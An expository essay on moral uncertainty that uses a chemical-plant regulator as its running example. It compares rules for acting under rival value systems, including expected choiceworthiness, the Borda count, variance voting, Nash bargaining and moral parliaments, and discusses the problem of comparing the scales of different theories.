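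James Lenman proposed instead that a person who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. She can have ordinary credences about that. But a non-cognitivist must describe the improved self in purely factual terms, such as "fully informed and clever", and the person can still doubt whether someone who fits that description would be right. Michael Ridge tried to include this doubt by adding a second factor, the strength of her desire to follow the ideal adviser relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues point out that falling in love would then strengthen her other desires and so make her less certain of all her moral views. Using absolute strength does not help, because a depression that weakened all her desires would eliminate her moral certainty.

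Andrew Sepielli used an attitude called "being for" to separate certitude from importance. On his account, a person who is very sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming it weakly. But a utilitarian who thinks that blame does no good might be certain that murder is wrong and still not be for blaming murderers.

Ridge has since given up his own account. In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) argues that non-cognitivists should copy what realists say about credence in general. On one common view, a person's credence is a matter of how she would bet. Betting is meant broadly here, so anyone who crosses a road bets that the drivers will stop at the light. Someone who believes that liars will suffer in the afterlife if lying is wrong bets that it isn't wrong whenever she lies. An atheist can make such bets too, if she wants to do the right thing whatever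 it turns out to be. The approach has known difficulties, for example that how a person bets on one claim depends on her credences in others, but these also arise for ordinary factual beliefs, such as whether the drivers will stop.

Ridge's defence works only if non-cognitivists can already explain how an attitude can be true or false and how it can occur inside an "if" clause. But it puts moral and factual credences on one scale, which the regulator needs in order to use her credence in Rights and her credence in a leak in the same calculation. Accounts based on the strength of desires make it hard to see how the two credences could be comparable.

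The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds that one non-cognitivist account of "ought" leaves no room for moral uncertainty. He suggests the simpler solution of giving up non-cognitivism and accepting that people have genuine moral beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues say only that non-cognitivism faces considerable obstacles, not that it is false.

Other non-cognitivists define moral doubt differently. Makins, in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, identifies it with ambivalence, meaning conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. Ambivalence comes in degrees and can change over time. Robinson and Steele (2022), in *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, use the formal similarity between moral uncertainty and a choice with several objectives. If either proposal is right, being unsure between Welfare and Rights is close to being torn between them, and 0.6 looks more like a weight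 than a credence.

### What fifty-fifty leaves out

A regulator who is 0.5 sure that Run is better than Close may have studied the arguments for years and found them evenly balanced, or she may have first heard of the question this morning. By convention, Eckersley also assigns 0.5 to options that appear exactly equal. The small-improvement test distinguishes equality from disagreement between value systems. Adding the free clinic to Run raises the probability to 1 if the options were equal, but leaves it at 0.5 if Welfare and Rights disagree.

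A person who gives a probability of 0.5 may also be torn. Ridge borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which Sally looks at Tom, whose hair is thinning. She is ambivalent about calling him bald, but she does not think she is ignorant of anything about his head. Ridge contrasts her with people who agonise over whether the meaning they would find in having a child outweighs the pleasures of a life without one, and who feel that more thought could help. A probability of 0.5 fits both cases equally well, so we cannot tell from it which kind of person gave it.

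One reply is to use a set of credences instead of a single one. The regulator's credence in Welfare might range from 0.48 to 0.52 if she has weighed the evidence, and from 0.1 to 0.9 if she has hardly begun. MacAskill and colleagues mostly write as if credences were precise, but they say that nothing in their book depends on this. The LSE post on moral uncertainty points out that a person may lack the experience to give outcomes determinate values, just as she may lack the evidence to give them precise probabilities. Decision theories often treat the two cases differently.

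A set of pairs, each joining one probability function to one utility function, covers both gaps. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a leak at 0.01 and the resulting loss at 1,000 units, while another puts the chance at 0.1 and the loss at 100. Both expect a loss of 10, so both would reject a refit costing 20. If the regulator keeps the probabilities and the losses in two separate sets, she also has to consider a chance of 0.1 with a loss of 1,000, which gives an expected loss of 100 and makes the refit look worthwhile. Keeping the pairs together preserves the advisers' agreement. She may still have reason to doubt that agreement, since the advisers disagree about both the facts and the values, and the two disagreements happen to cancel out.

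Pairs also let the modeller distinguish being torn from being ignorant. A torn regulator can be certain that both values matter and have several utility functions, one for each exchange rate she finds acceptable. An ignorant regulator divides her credence between rival value systems. MacAskill and colleagues allow mixtures of the two. They represent a theory that leaves some comparisons open as a set of complete scorings, each of which respects every comparison the theory does make, and a person can have a credence in that theory as in any other.

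A credence in Welfare between 0.4 and 0.6 produces the same weighted scores as a weight for Welfare between 0.4 and 0.6, so we can't tell from the mathematics which description is right. The only difference is that a good argument for Welfare ought to change the credence but not necessarily the weight.

Wide sets of credences can prevent learning. Suppose the ignorant regulator admits every credence in Welfare strictly between 0 and 1. New evidence that favours Welfare by three to one triples the odds in each member of the set, so 0.5 becomes 0.75. But the set already contained all possible odds, so tripling them produces the same set. However much of this evidence she collects, she remains exactly as uncertain as before. To learn anything, she must exclude some extreme credences at the start, and she may have no better reason for a boundary at 0.1 than she had for a precise 0.5.

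### If none of the systems is right

If the regulator's credences in Welfare, Rights and Livelihoods add up to 1, she gives every other value system a probability of zero. All three might be wrong, and she would then be certain of something false. No amount of evidence would correct her through the usual rule for updating probabilities, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A consideration that no philosopher has thought of yet is the counterpart of Bradley and Drechsler's state-space uncertainty, the possibility of a plant failure that no engineer has listed.

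She can reserve some credence, say 0.1, for "some other system" and scale the rest down. The listed systems that favour Run over Close then have a total credence of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The unknown system might favour either option, so the probability that Run is better lies between 0.63 and 0.73. Where all the listed systems agree, the probability that their shared verdict is right is now at least 0.9 instead of 1. These figures represent her uncertainty more honestly than the original ones. But the size of the reserve is a guess, and an unknown system has no scores for her to average.

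Including every conceivable moral theory in the list may cause worse problems. According to *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023), even very minimal definitions of a moral theory imply that the average choiceworthiness of an option over such theories is undefined, and any rule for deciding under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. The journal later issued a notice about the article. A short list of systems scored on a common scale has a defined average, so the regulator avoids this problem if she leaves out most conceivable theories.

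Another way to avoid an incomplete list is to assign credences only to single considerations, as MacAskill and colleagues allow. For example, "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers to whether killing is equivalent to letting die, provided the question makes sense. But neither answer is enough to rank Run, Retrofit and Close.

There may also be no correct complete ranking, either because some options are incomparable or because there are no truths about value. Eckersley's formula excludes this possibility by making P(A > B) and P(B > A) add up to 1. If the regulator has a credence of 0.1 that nothing settles how Run and Close compare, the two probabilities should add up to 0.9. A weaker form of his theorem still holds. No transitive ranking, complete or not, satisfies every condition in a cycle of n conditions, so at least one condition must go unsatisfied with probability 1/n or more.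 But it may now go unsatisfied only because the ranking doesn't compare its two options.

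## How can rival value systems be combined into one decision?

The regulator cannot determine which order to sign from her credences alone, which are 0.6 in Welfare and 0.4 in Rights. Philosophers have proposed several rules for making the choice, most of them borrowed from decision theory, elections or bargaining, but these rules lead to different decisions about the plant. Other philosophers think she needs no such rule, because what she ought to do does not depend on her uncertainty about what is right.

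### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson defend versions of this last view. Roughly, if Rights is the correct system, the regulator ought to close the plant, even though she mistakenly has higher credence in Welfare. Harman also denies that this mistake would excuse the regulator, because she thinks anyone who believes a wrong act is required already cares too little about what makes it wrong.

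MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has more than one sense. Their example is a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne, though with a disability, or cure Charlotte completely. Half a vial each would save both, at slightly less than half the welfare they would have if healthy. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. On the first view she should give the whole vial to Anne, on the second she should give it all to Charlotte, and on both views splitting it is slightly wrong.

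Susan should still split the drug, since either alternative risks a grave wrong. If "should" meant the same here as in the two moral views, this conclusion would contradict both, and she would have to revise her credences. But nobody thinks she has to change her mind about chimpanzees before she can split the drug. So there must be a second sense of "should" that depends on her credences. MacAskill and colleagues call an act "appropriate" in this sense if a rational and conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would not prefer any other. The regulator needs this second sense to defend Retrofit, because neither of her systems ranks it first.

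Weatherson also objects that people who hedge between moral theories care about rightness as such, when they should care about the people affected. But a person can care about both, and Weatherson allows that someone may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or a case of free riding. This seems to cover the regulator, since she cares about both the neighbours' consent and total benefit and is unsure only how much each matters.

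Another of Weatherson's arguments concerns self-interest. Bob could stop on his way home at an art gallery he knows he won't enjoy. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that seeing beautiful things is good for him even if he doesn't enjoy them. In fact it isn't, and Weatherson sees no mistake in Bob's walking home. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a visit would take time Bob could enjoy in other ways. If he had two equally long routes home and only one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one. This exchange settles little, because someone who shares Weatherson's intuition about the gallery will probably also see no mistake in taking the other route.

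The argument from Susan's case is better, but it shows only that we can ask what it is sensible for a person to do given their moral beliefs. Harman and Weatherson could accept this and still deny that the answer matters morally. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the second "ought" is moral, rational or something else.

### Following the likeliest system

One simple rule, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on the value system one finds most likely to be right. Edward Gracely recommended it in 1996, arguing that we can't meaningfully compare how much importance rival theories attach to an act. The regulator finds Welfare most likely, so she picks Run.

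The rule's result depends on how she counts systems. Suppose she notices two versions of Welfare that measure benefit slightly differently but give the same scores for the plant. She divides her 0.6 equally between them, giving each 0.3. Rights, at 0.4, is now her favourite, so she closes the plant, though she has learned nothing new about its dangers or about what she owes the neighbours.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule that a person should follow the theory she has most confidence in, would count two theories as one if she is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that almost any theory then splits into many versions, each with very little of her confidence. For example, she might be 98 per cent sure that benefits to the worse-off matter more than equal benefits to the better-off, but have no idea how much more.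 She therefore gives 98 versions of this view 1 per cent each. If she gives utilitarianism the remaining 2 per cent, it becomes her favourite theory, and the rule requires her to follow it even when all 98 versions forbid what it recommends.

She can avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be best, instead of following the system most likely to be right. For the regulator, that option is again Run, with probability 0.6. But both rules ignore how much is at stake. They would still pick Run even if Retrofit scored only 0.1 lower than Run on Welfare and much higher on Rights.

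### Weighting the scores by credence

Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. It treats value systems the way expected utility theory treats states of the world:

EC(A) = Σ credence(S) × score of A on S

On the common scale that the example stipulates, the results are:

- Run: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60
- Retrofit: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72
- Close: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40

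The regulator should therefore order the refit, and any credence in Welfare between 1/3 and 3/4 would give the same answer.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that we should treat moral and factual uncertainty alike. We can assign a probability to a moral theory even though it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The same is true of the claim that the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7, and a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is. They also imagine Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether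 to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

The difficulty is that the decision depends on how the value systems are placed on a common scale. If we divide the Rights scores by ten, the results become 60, 50.4 and 4, and Run wins. There are also large questions about whether real value systems have a common scale, and what to do about a system whose stakes are so high that it outweighs all the others.

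Critics also complain that the rule demands too much. Peter Singer argues that failing to give a large part of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Few people can be certain that he is mistaken, and every view permits giving, so the rule seems to require everybody to give. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person should also have some credence in the view that, all things considered, she has more reason to spend the money on herself and her family. What the rule requires then depends on her credence in each view and on how bad each mistake would be. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. From intuitions about rescues at that price, they judge that keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times. A credence of 0.1 in his view would then require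 giving, but a credence below 0.01 would not. They call this argument very rough, but it shows that the rule doesn't require people to act on every slight chance that they have a duty.

### Treating value systems as voters

Some value systems only rank the options. As MacAskill and colleagues read Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. We can't average such a ranking with other value systems. But elections produce decisions from rankings alone, so we can treat each system as a voter and weight its vote by our credence in it.

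MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it:

Borda(A) = Σ credence(S) × number of options that S ranks below A

Run wins with a score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, since it gets two points from Welfare and none from Rights. Retrofit gets one point from each and scores 1.0. Close gets two points from Rights and scores 0.8.

The Borda count doesn't always agree with My Favourite Theory. Julia, a judge, is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but an acquittal would cause a deadly riot. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him, and her three moral views rank these options as follows:

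| Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
| 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

Under her favourite theory, she should convict, but the Borda scores favour a retrial, which every view ranks first or second. A retrial scores 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting.

Voting theorists often prefer Condorcet methods, which choose the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. For the regulator this is Run, because a system with more than half her credence decides every such vote. But when no option beats all the others, raising the credence in a view can make these methods switch to an option that the view ranks lower. MacAskill and colleagues describe a military commander with four options and five moral views. One Condorcet method selects equipping her soldiers with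 heavier weapons. She then hears a good argument for the fifth view, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing a munitions factory, which the fifth view ranks below the heavier weapons. Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method has this defect in some cases, while the Borda count never does.

A different weakness of the Borda count is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the plant's owner submits a second refit plan, identical to Retrofit except for a slightly slower schedule, so both systems rank it just below Retrofit. Run now gets three points from Welfare and scores 1.8. Retrofit gets two points from each system and scores 2.0, so it replaces Run as the winner.

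MacAskill and colleagues propose amending the rule to include a measure of how much of the range of possibilities each option takes up, so that near-copies need not count as separate full options. This does not always restore the original result. Suppose each refit plan counts as half an option, and we score an option by the weight ranked below it minus the weight ranked above it. Retrofit then scores 0.5 and Run scores 0.4. For Run to win, the regulator would have to count the slower plan as less than 0.4 of an option.

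The count also ranks a compromise no higher than a gamble. With a credence of 0.5 in each system, Run, Retrofit and Close all score 1.0, even though Retrofit is second-best on both systems and Run and Close are each worst on one. MacAskill and colleagues accept the tie because they see a preference for Retrofit here as a form of risk aversion, which their version of expected choiceworthiness also leaves out.

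### Giving each system an equal say

The regulator also knows how far apart Welfare and Rights each place the options, but the Borda count takes off one point for every step down a ranking, however large the step. A better rule would use the distances within each system, even if the systems share no common scale.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested stretching or shrinking each system until its best and worst scores match those of the others. The regulator's two columns already run from 0 to 100, so his rule gives 60, 72 and 40 again. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours systems that put nearly every option at the top or the bottom. Their remedy, variance voting, equalises a measure of spread that takes all the scores into account:

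new score = (old score − average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the average, and the variance is its square. The Welfare scores have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of about 43.2. For Rights, the figures are about 53.3 and 41.1. Weighting the new scores by credence gives:

| Option | Welfare | Rights | Weighted total |
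|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.93 | −1.30 | 0.04 |
| Retrofit | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Close | −1.39 | 1.14 | −0.38 |

A value system that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision. If we treat a system's scores as the coordinates of a point, the standard deviation of the scores is proportional to the distance from that point to the nearest point with all coordinates equal. Giving all systems the same standard deviation therefore puts them equally far from having no influence, which is a reasonable way to define "equal say".

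But the spread depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add Abandon, which means leaving the plant with its tanks full of chlorine. It scores −1,000 on Welfare and −10 on Rights, the worst on both. The standard deviation of Welfare rises to about 461, so the normalized Welfare differences among the other three options shrink to almost nothing. Close now scores 0.82 and Retrofit 0.57, so under this method, adding an option that nobody would consider means the regulator should close the plant.

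Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that one can prevent this by measuring the spread only among options that no other option beats on every system. One could also measure it across every choice that might arise, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each choice.

### Bargaining between value systems

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a different rule, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Imagine that each system has an advocate who cares only about that system's score. The advocates have to agree on an option, and if they fail, each gets a fixed score d, called the disagreement point. The weighted Nash solution is the option that makes this product as large as possible:

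N(A) = Π (score of A on S − d on S)^credence(S)

Here Π means we multiply the terms for all the systems. If the disagreement point is each system's worst score, d is 0 for both Welfare and Rights. Run then gets 100^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0, and Close also gets 0. Retrofit gets 80^0.6 × 60^0.4, or about 71, so it wins. No lottery among the three options does better.

This rule needs no common scale, because dividing all the Rights scores by ten divides every product by the same number. It also doesn't matter whether the regulator counts Welfare as one system or two. However, she does have to choose a disagreement point, which in real bargaining is usually what happens if the talks fail. Nothing happens when imaginary advocates fail to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates without finding any of them clearly right.

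What happens if the advocates fail to agree can determine the result. Suppose failure leads to a lottery in which each advocate gets her favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in her system. Welfare's advocate then expects 60 and Rights' advocate expects 40. Retrofit gives each of them 20 more, and it wins again. But if failure means that the regulator does nothing, the plant keeps running. Welfare's advocate already has her maximum of 100, so she would refuse any change, and the solution is Run.

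The Nash rule often favours compromise, which may seem attractive because people who are unsure whether poverty or animal suffering matters more often want to divide a donation between the two. If the value of the money on each view is proportional to the amount given, maximising expected choiceworthiness never requires such a division, while the Nash rule can. But the Nash rule ranks dividing the donation equally with tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner, since each value system's expected score is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donation would be equally happy with the coin. At the plant, if the refit were unavailable, a regulator following the rule would hold a lottery with a 0.6 chance of Run and a 0.4 chance of Close.

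A more serious problem arises when somebody has several decisions to make. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score and the second the common-sense score:

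| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she bargains over both decisions together, the Nash rule requires her to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. Each theory then decides the question that matters more under that theory. If she bargains over each decision separately, neither advocate has anything to trade, and the rule requires her to toss a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories instead of 9. In principle she should consider every decision of her life at once, but nobody can, and any smaller set of decisions seems arbitrary.

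Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that expected choiceworthiness has no direct counterpart to this problem as long as the two questions are separable under each theory. That is true if the scale stays fixed from one decision to the next, but not for variance voting if Jenny rescales the scores for each decision, because any choice between two options then has equal stakes under both theories. She would get a tie if she decided each question separately and the sensible compromise if she decided them together.

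They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, because of how it treats gambles and the problem with separate decisions. They think the best argument against this conclusion is that bargaining gives somewhat less power to unlikely theories with enormous stakes.

### Parliaments and shares

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched a "moral parliament", which combines voting with bargaining. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. Under ordinary majority rule, Welfare's 60 of the 100 delegates could ignore the other 40 and choose Run. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

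If the regulator's delegates all vote for their own favourites, they expect a 60 per cent chance of Run and a 40 per cent chance of Close. The Welfare delegates expect a score of 60, and the Rights delegates expect 40. Retrofit would give them 80 and 60, so both groups gain by agreeing to vote for it. The result depends on the delegates keeping their agreement, since a Welfare delegate who switched back to Run would expect to gain a little. In more complicated cases it also depends on how they negotiate, so the parliament is more a way of thinking about a decision than a formula for making one.

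Another approach is to give each system a share of one's money and time. Michael Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) defends a version in which imaginary sub-agents, each certain of one theory, receive resources in proportion to credence and may trade with one another. If they want unrelated things, each spends its own share. A donor with 0.6 credence in a view that prioritizes reducing extinction risk and 0.4 in one that prioritizes reducing poverty would divide her donations 60 to 40, which matches what many donors think they should do.

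Sub-agents that want conflicting things can often do better by trading. Suppose the regulator has ten identical plants whose scores we can add up. Dividing the plants between the sub-agents in proportion to credence would mean running six and closing four, which gives Welfare 600 and Rights 400. If she retrofits all ten, Welfare gets 800 and Rights gets 600, so both sub-agents should agree to that.

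A single choice is harder to divide between moral views than resources are. Plant suggests that sub-agents, each representing one view, can also trade over time. In his example, somebody has a credence of 0.4 in a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and 0.6 in a view on which it is permissible. The second sub-agent hardly cares about meat, so it could give it up in return for more charity work later. It could also use its greater weight to insist on getting its way, but then it could not expect cooperation when it needed the other's resources.

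He thinks this kind of bargaining is better than maximising expected choiceworthiness, though he too is tentative. He responds to the problem of separate decisions by saying that planning a life is complicated even for people with no moral doubts. This is true, but Jenny still doesn't know which decisions to bargain over together.

Another difficulty, according to Plant, is that a person who is unsure about ethics has reason to study it, but sub-agents who are already certain do not seem to. He suspects that one of them would oppose further study for fear of losing part of its share. But a sub-agent who is certain that its theory is true should expect careful study to raise the person's credence in that theory, so both sub-agents might vote for more philosophy. They would do so to win a larger share, however, rather than to find out what is right.

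### Every rule has a weak spot

Four small changes to the plant example show where the main rules are vulnerable. In the Nash column, each system's disagreement point is its worst score across all options, including Abandon.

| Change | Favourite theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Borda | Variance voting | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Run | Retrofit | Run | Retrofit | Retrofit |
| Welfare split into two versions | Close | Retrofit | Run | Retrofit | Retrofit |
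| Rights scores divided by ten | Run | Run | Run | Retrofit | Retrofit |
| Slower refit plan added | Run | Retrofit | Retrofit | Retrofit | Retrofit |
| Abandon added | Run | Retrofit | Run | Close | Close |

Only expected choiceworthiness gives a different result when the Rights scores are divided by ten. This is appropriate if the systems really share a scale, because much less is then at stake on Rights, but the change should not affect the decision if the scale is just a convention. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend expected choiceworthiness when the systems share a scale, variance voting when the differences between scores are meaningful within each system but there is no common scale, and the Borda count when the systems give only rankings.

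The regulator may be unsure which rule is right, as well as which value system is. She could assign credences to the rules, but she would then need another rule to combine them, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people can't be uncertain at infinitely many levels, so she should go up until she reaches a level at which she has no doubt and follow the theory she finds there. They concede that this procedure needs more work, for instance because a person who doubts every level can't use it. Counting the rules that favour each option would itself be a rule that needs a defence, so she can't settle the matter just by noting that three of the five rules pick Retrofit in the original example.

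### Credences that depend on the option

The rules so far use the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a machine should sometimes adjust them separately for each option. They consider systems that combine the moral views of a population, where the credence in a theory represents the share of people who support it. People usually give opinions on simplified cases, but the machine has to act in real ones, where some theories may be hard to apply reliably.

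In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, which uses established rules where they exist and calculates consequences otherwise, the scores are 4 and 3, so saving the insulin scores higher under both theories. The initial credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4.

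The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so every score that depends on such a prediction gets a reliability of 0.1. The two-level theory scores the right room by a simple rule about saving lives, which gets a reliability of 1. For each room, the robot multiplies the credences by the reliabilities and then rescales them to add up to 1:

| | Left room: score | Left room: credence | Right room: score | Right room: credence |
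|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot therefore goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Expected choiceworthiness can't violate this principle when the credences are the same for every option, because each term in the better option's sum is then larger.

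Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem affects a broad class of rules. Their theorem assumes that credences may differ from option to option and that any combination of credences could arise in some context. It also assumes that whenever one theory scores A higher than another theory scores B, some combination of credences makes the rule put A above B. Expected choiceworthiness meets this last condition. The condition involves comparing scores across theories, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to rules that use only rankings.

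Szabo and Modgil see the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. In a well-known example from Berkeley admissions, men had a higher admission rate overall, although women generally did as well or better within departments. More women had applied to the departments that were hard to get into. In the robot's case, the low-scoring theory has most of the weight for the left room, and the high-scoring theory has most of it for the right. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not necessarily a defect.

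The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot chose well. The Berkeley weights came from where people had applied, whereas here the designers choose the weights, and similar ones could justify strange decisions. Both of the regulator's systems score running the plant with a free clinic one point higher than running it without. Suppose she keeps her credence of 0.6 in Welfare for the plain version, but lowers it to 0.5 for the version with the clinic because the clinic's benefits are hard to predict. The expected scores are then 60 without the clinic and 51 with it, so by expected score she should refuse a clinic that both systems rank as an improvement.

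A more orthodox approach would leave the credences in the theories unchanged and treat the unreliable prediction as uncertainty about facts. The robot would consider how long the blockade might last and how many patients might need the insulin, and average over these possibilities within each theory. If the left-hand room still scored higher on both theories, the robot should go there. If it didn't, the theories would no longer agree on that room, and choosing the right-hand room would not violate the weak Pareto principle.

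## What if the value systems share no scale, or an extreme one dominates?

Retrofit's winning score of 72 depends on a stipulation that one point on Rights is worth one point on Welfare. Neither value system implies this. If the regulator multiplies every Rights score by a positive number k, as an interval scale allows, the expected choiceworthiness of her options becomes:

- Run: 60
- Retrofit: 48 + 24k
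- Close: 40k

The rule selects Run if k is below 0.5, Retrofit if k is between 0.5 and 3, and Close if k is above 3. She cannot use the rule to decide which order to sign until k is fixed.

Some philosophers think nothing could establish a common scale for different value systems. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, quotes Edward Gracely, who calls comparisons across theories "essentially meaningless", and lists several others who are similarly sceptical. Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for the worse-off. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the prioritarian ranking is the same whether prioritarians care more than utilitarians about the badly off or less about the well-off.

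Other comparisons seem easy. Suppose two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans, but only one also counts animals. Someone who moves from the humans-only form to the other has not come to think that humans matter less. Cases like this suggest that some comparisons hold, even if many do not.

### Matching the spread of the scores

Structural methods set the scale using only the pattern of the numbers. Lockhart's method gives every system the same range, which makes k equal to 1 at the plant, while variance voting makes k about 1.05. The methods differ much more when a system puts almost every option at one of two extremes.

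Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist theory on which all lies are about equally and utterly wrong. The rest of her credence is in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony to saving ten billion lives. If we equalise the ranges across all possible options, one lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. She is then forbidden to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001 per cent. Equalising the variances instead shrinks the absolutist theory's range, because a theory that puts most options at its extremes has a large variance relative to its range.

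MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting for value systems that cannot be compared, but they reject every structural method as an account of how systems really compare. Suppose a world with 100 humans and 800 other animals scores 100 on a view that counts only humans, and 500 on a view that also counts each animal as half a human. If an empty world scores 0 on both views, equalising their ranges cuts the 500 to 100, and the humans' share of it from 100 to 20. Someone who started to care about animals would then have to care only a fifth as much about people as before.

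The methods also misdescribe a person who gradually loses his values. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, and finally of his own happiness. He seems to think less and less is at stake. But a structural account rescales his remaining values to fill the same range, so the stakes stay the same until he loses the last one, when they drop to zero.

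### Looking at what the systems claim

Another approach is to find a case on which both systems agree and use it to set the exchange rate between their units. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli each suggested this, but different cases can give contradictory rates. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16 and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one. If prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length, saving one girl is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to them and 9 to utilitarians, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If Annie and Betty are both 64 instead, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

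Christian Tarsney proposed comparing value systems through the kinds of reasons they share. If two systems both value beauty, he argues, we should assume that it matters equally in both unless we can explain a difference. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes the systems can be compared, which is what a sceptic denies.

They prefer a universal scale, on which choiceworthiness is a real quantity like mass. If everything were twice as massive, the ratios of mass would be the same, but many philosophers think the world would still be different. Similarly, two moral theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio of differences but differ in how much is at stake. Suppose a woman who has always given her family's welfare extra weight becomes convinced that everyone counts equally. She might conclude that her family matters only as much as she thought strangers did, or that strangers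 matter as much as she thought her family did. Both conclusions lead to the same rankings, but the second makes strangers' lives more important than she had thought.

On this account, "Rights" refers to a class of value systems with different values of k, and the regulator has to divide her credence among them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest doing this as in the rest of ethics, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. The account explains what a comparison would mean but gives her no way to measure k.

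If she divides her credence between exchange rates, the winner can also depend on which system's scores she keeps fixed. Suppose she thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. If she keeps the Welfare scores fixed and averages over the two sizes of Rights, the average k is 5.05, and Close wins with 202, against 169 for Retrofit and 60 for Run. If she instead keeps Rights fixed and averages over Welfare being ten times larger or ten times smaller, Run wins with 303, against 266 for Retrofit and 40 for Close. Both calculations represent the same two exchange rates. To choose between them, she must say which system's true size she is unsure of, and that makes sense only if something like the universal scale exists.

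### Deriving the scale from overall judgements

In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, Riedener (2020) works in the opposite direction. He uses facts about which options are better in light of a person's uncertainty to define the scale. His theorem concerns axiologies, which are theories about what is better or worse rather than about duties. Roughly, it has three assumptions:

1. Every axiology's ranking, which includes lotteries, satisfies the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. These are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
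2. The overall ranking, which takes the person's uncertainty into account, satisfies the same axioms.
3. The overall ranking satisfies a Pareto condition, so it respects any comparison on which all the axiologies agree.

The overall ranking therefore maximises expected value, on a scale that is unique in the respects that matter. The axioms give each ranking a utility function under which a lottery's value is the expected value of its prizes. By the Pareto condition, options that tie on every axiology tie overall, so overall value can depend only on the axiologies' scores. Since the overall value of a lottery must also be the expected value of its prizes, overall value must be a weighted sum of those scores. Dividing each axiology's weight by the credence in it gives its exchange rate.

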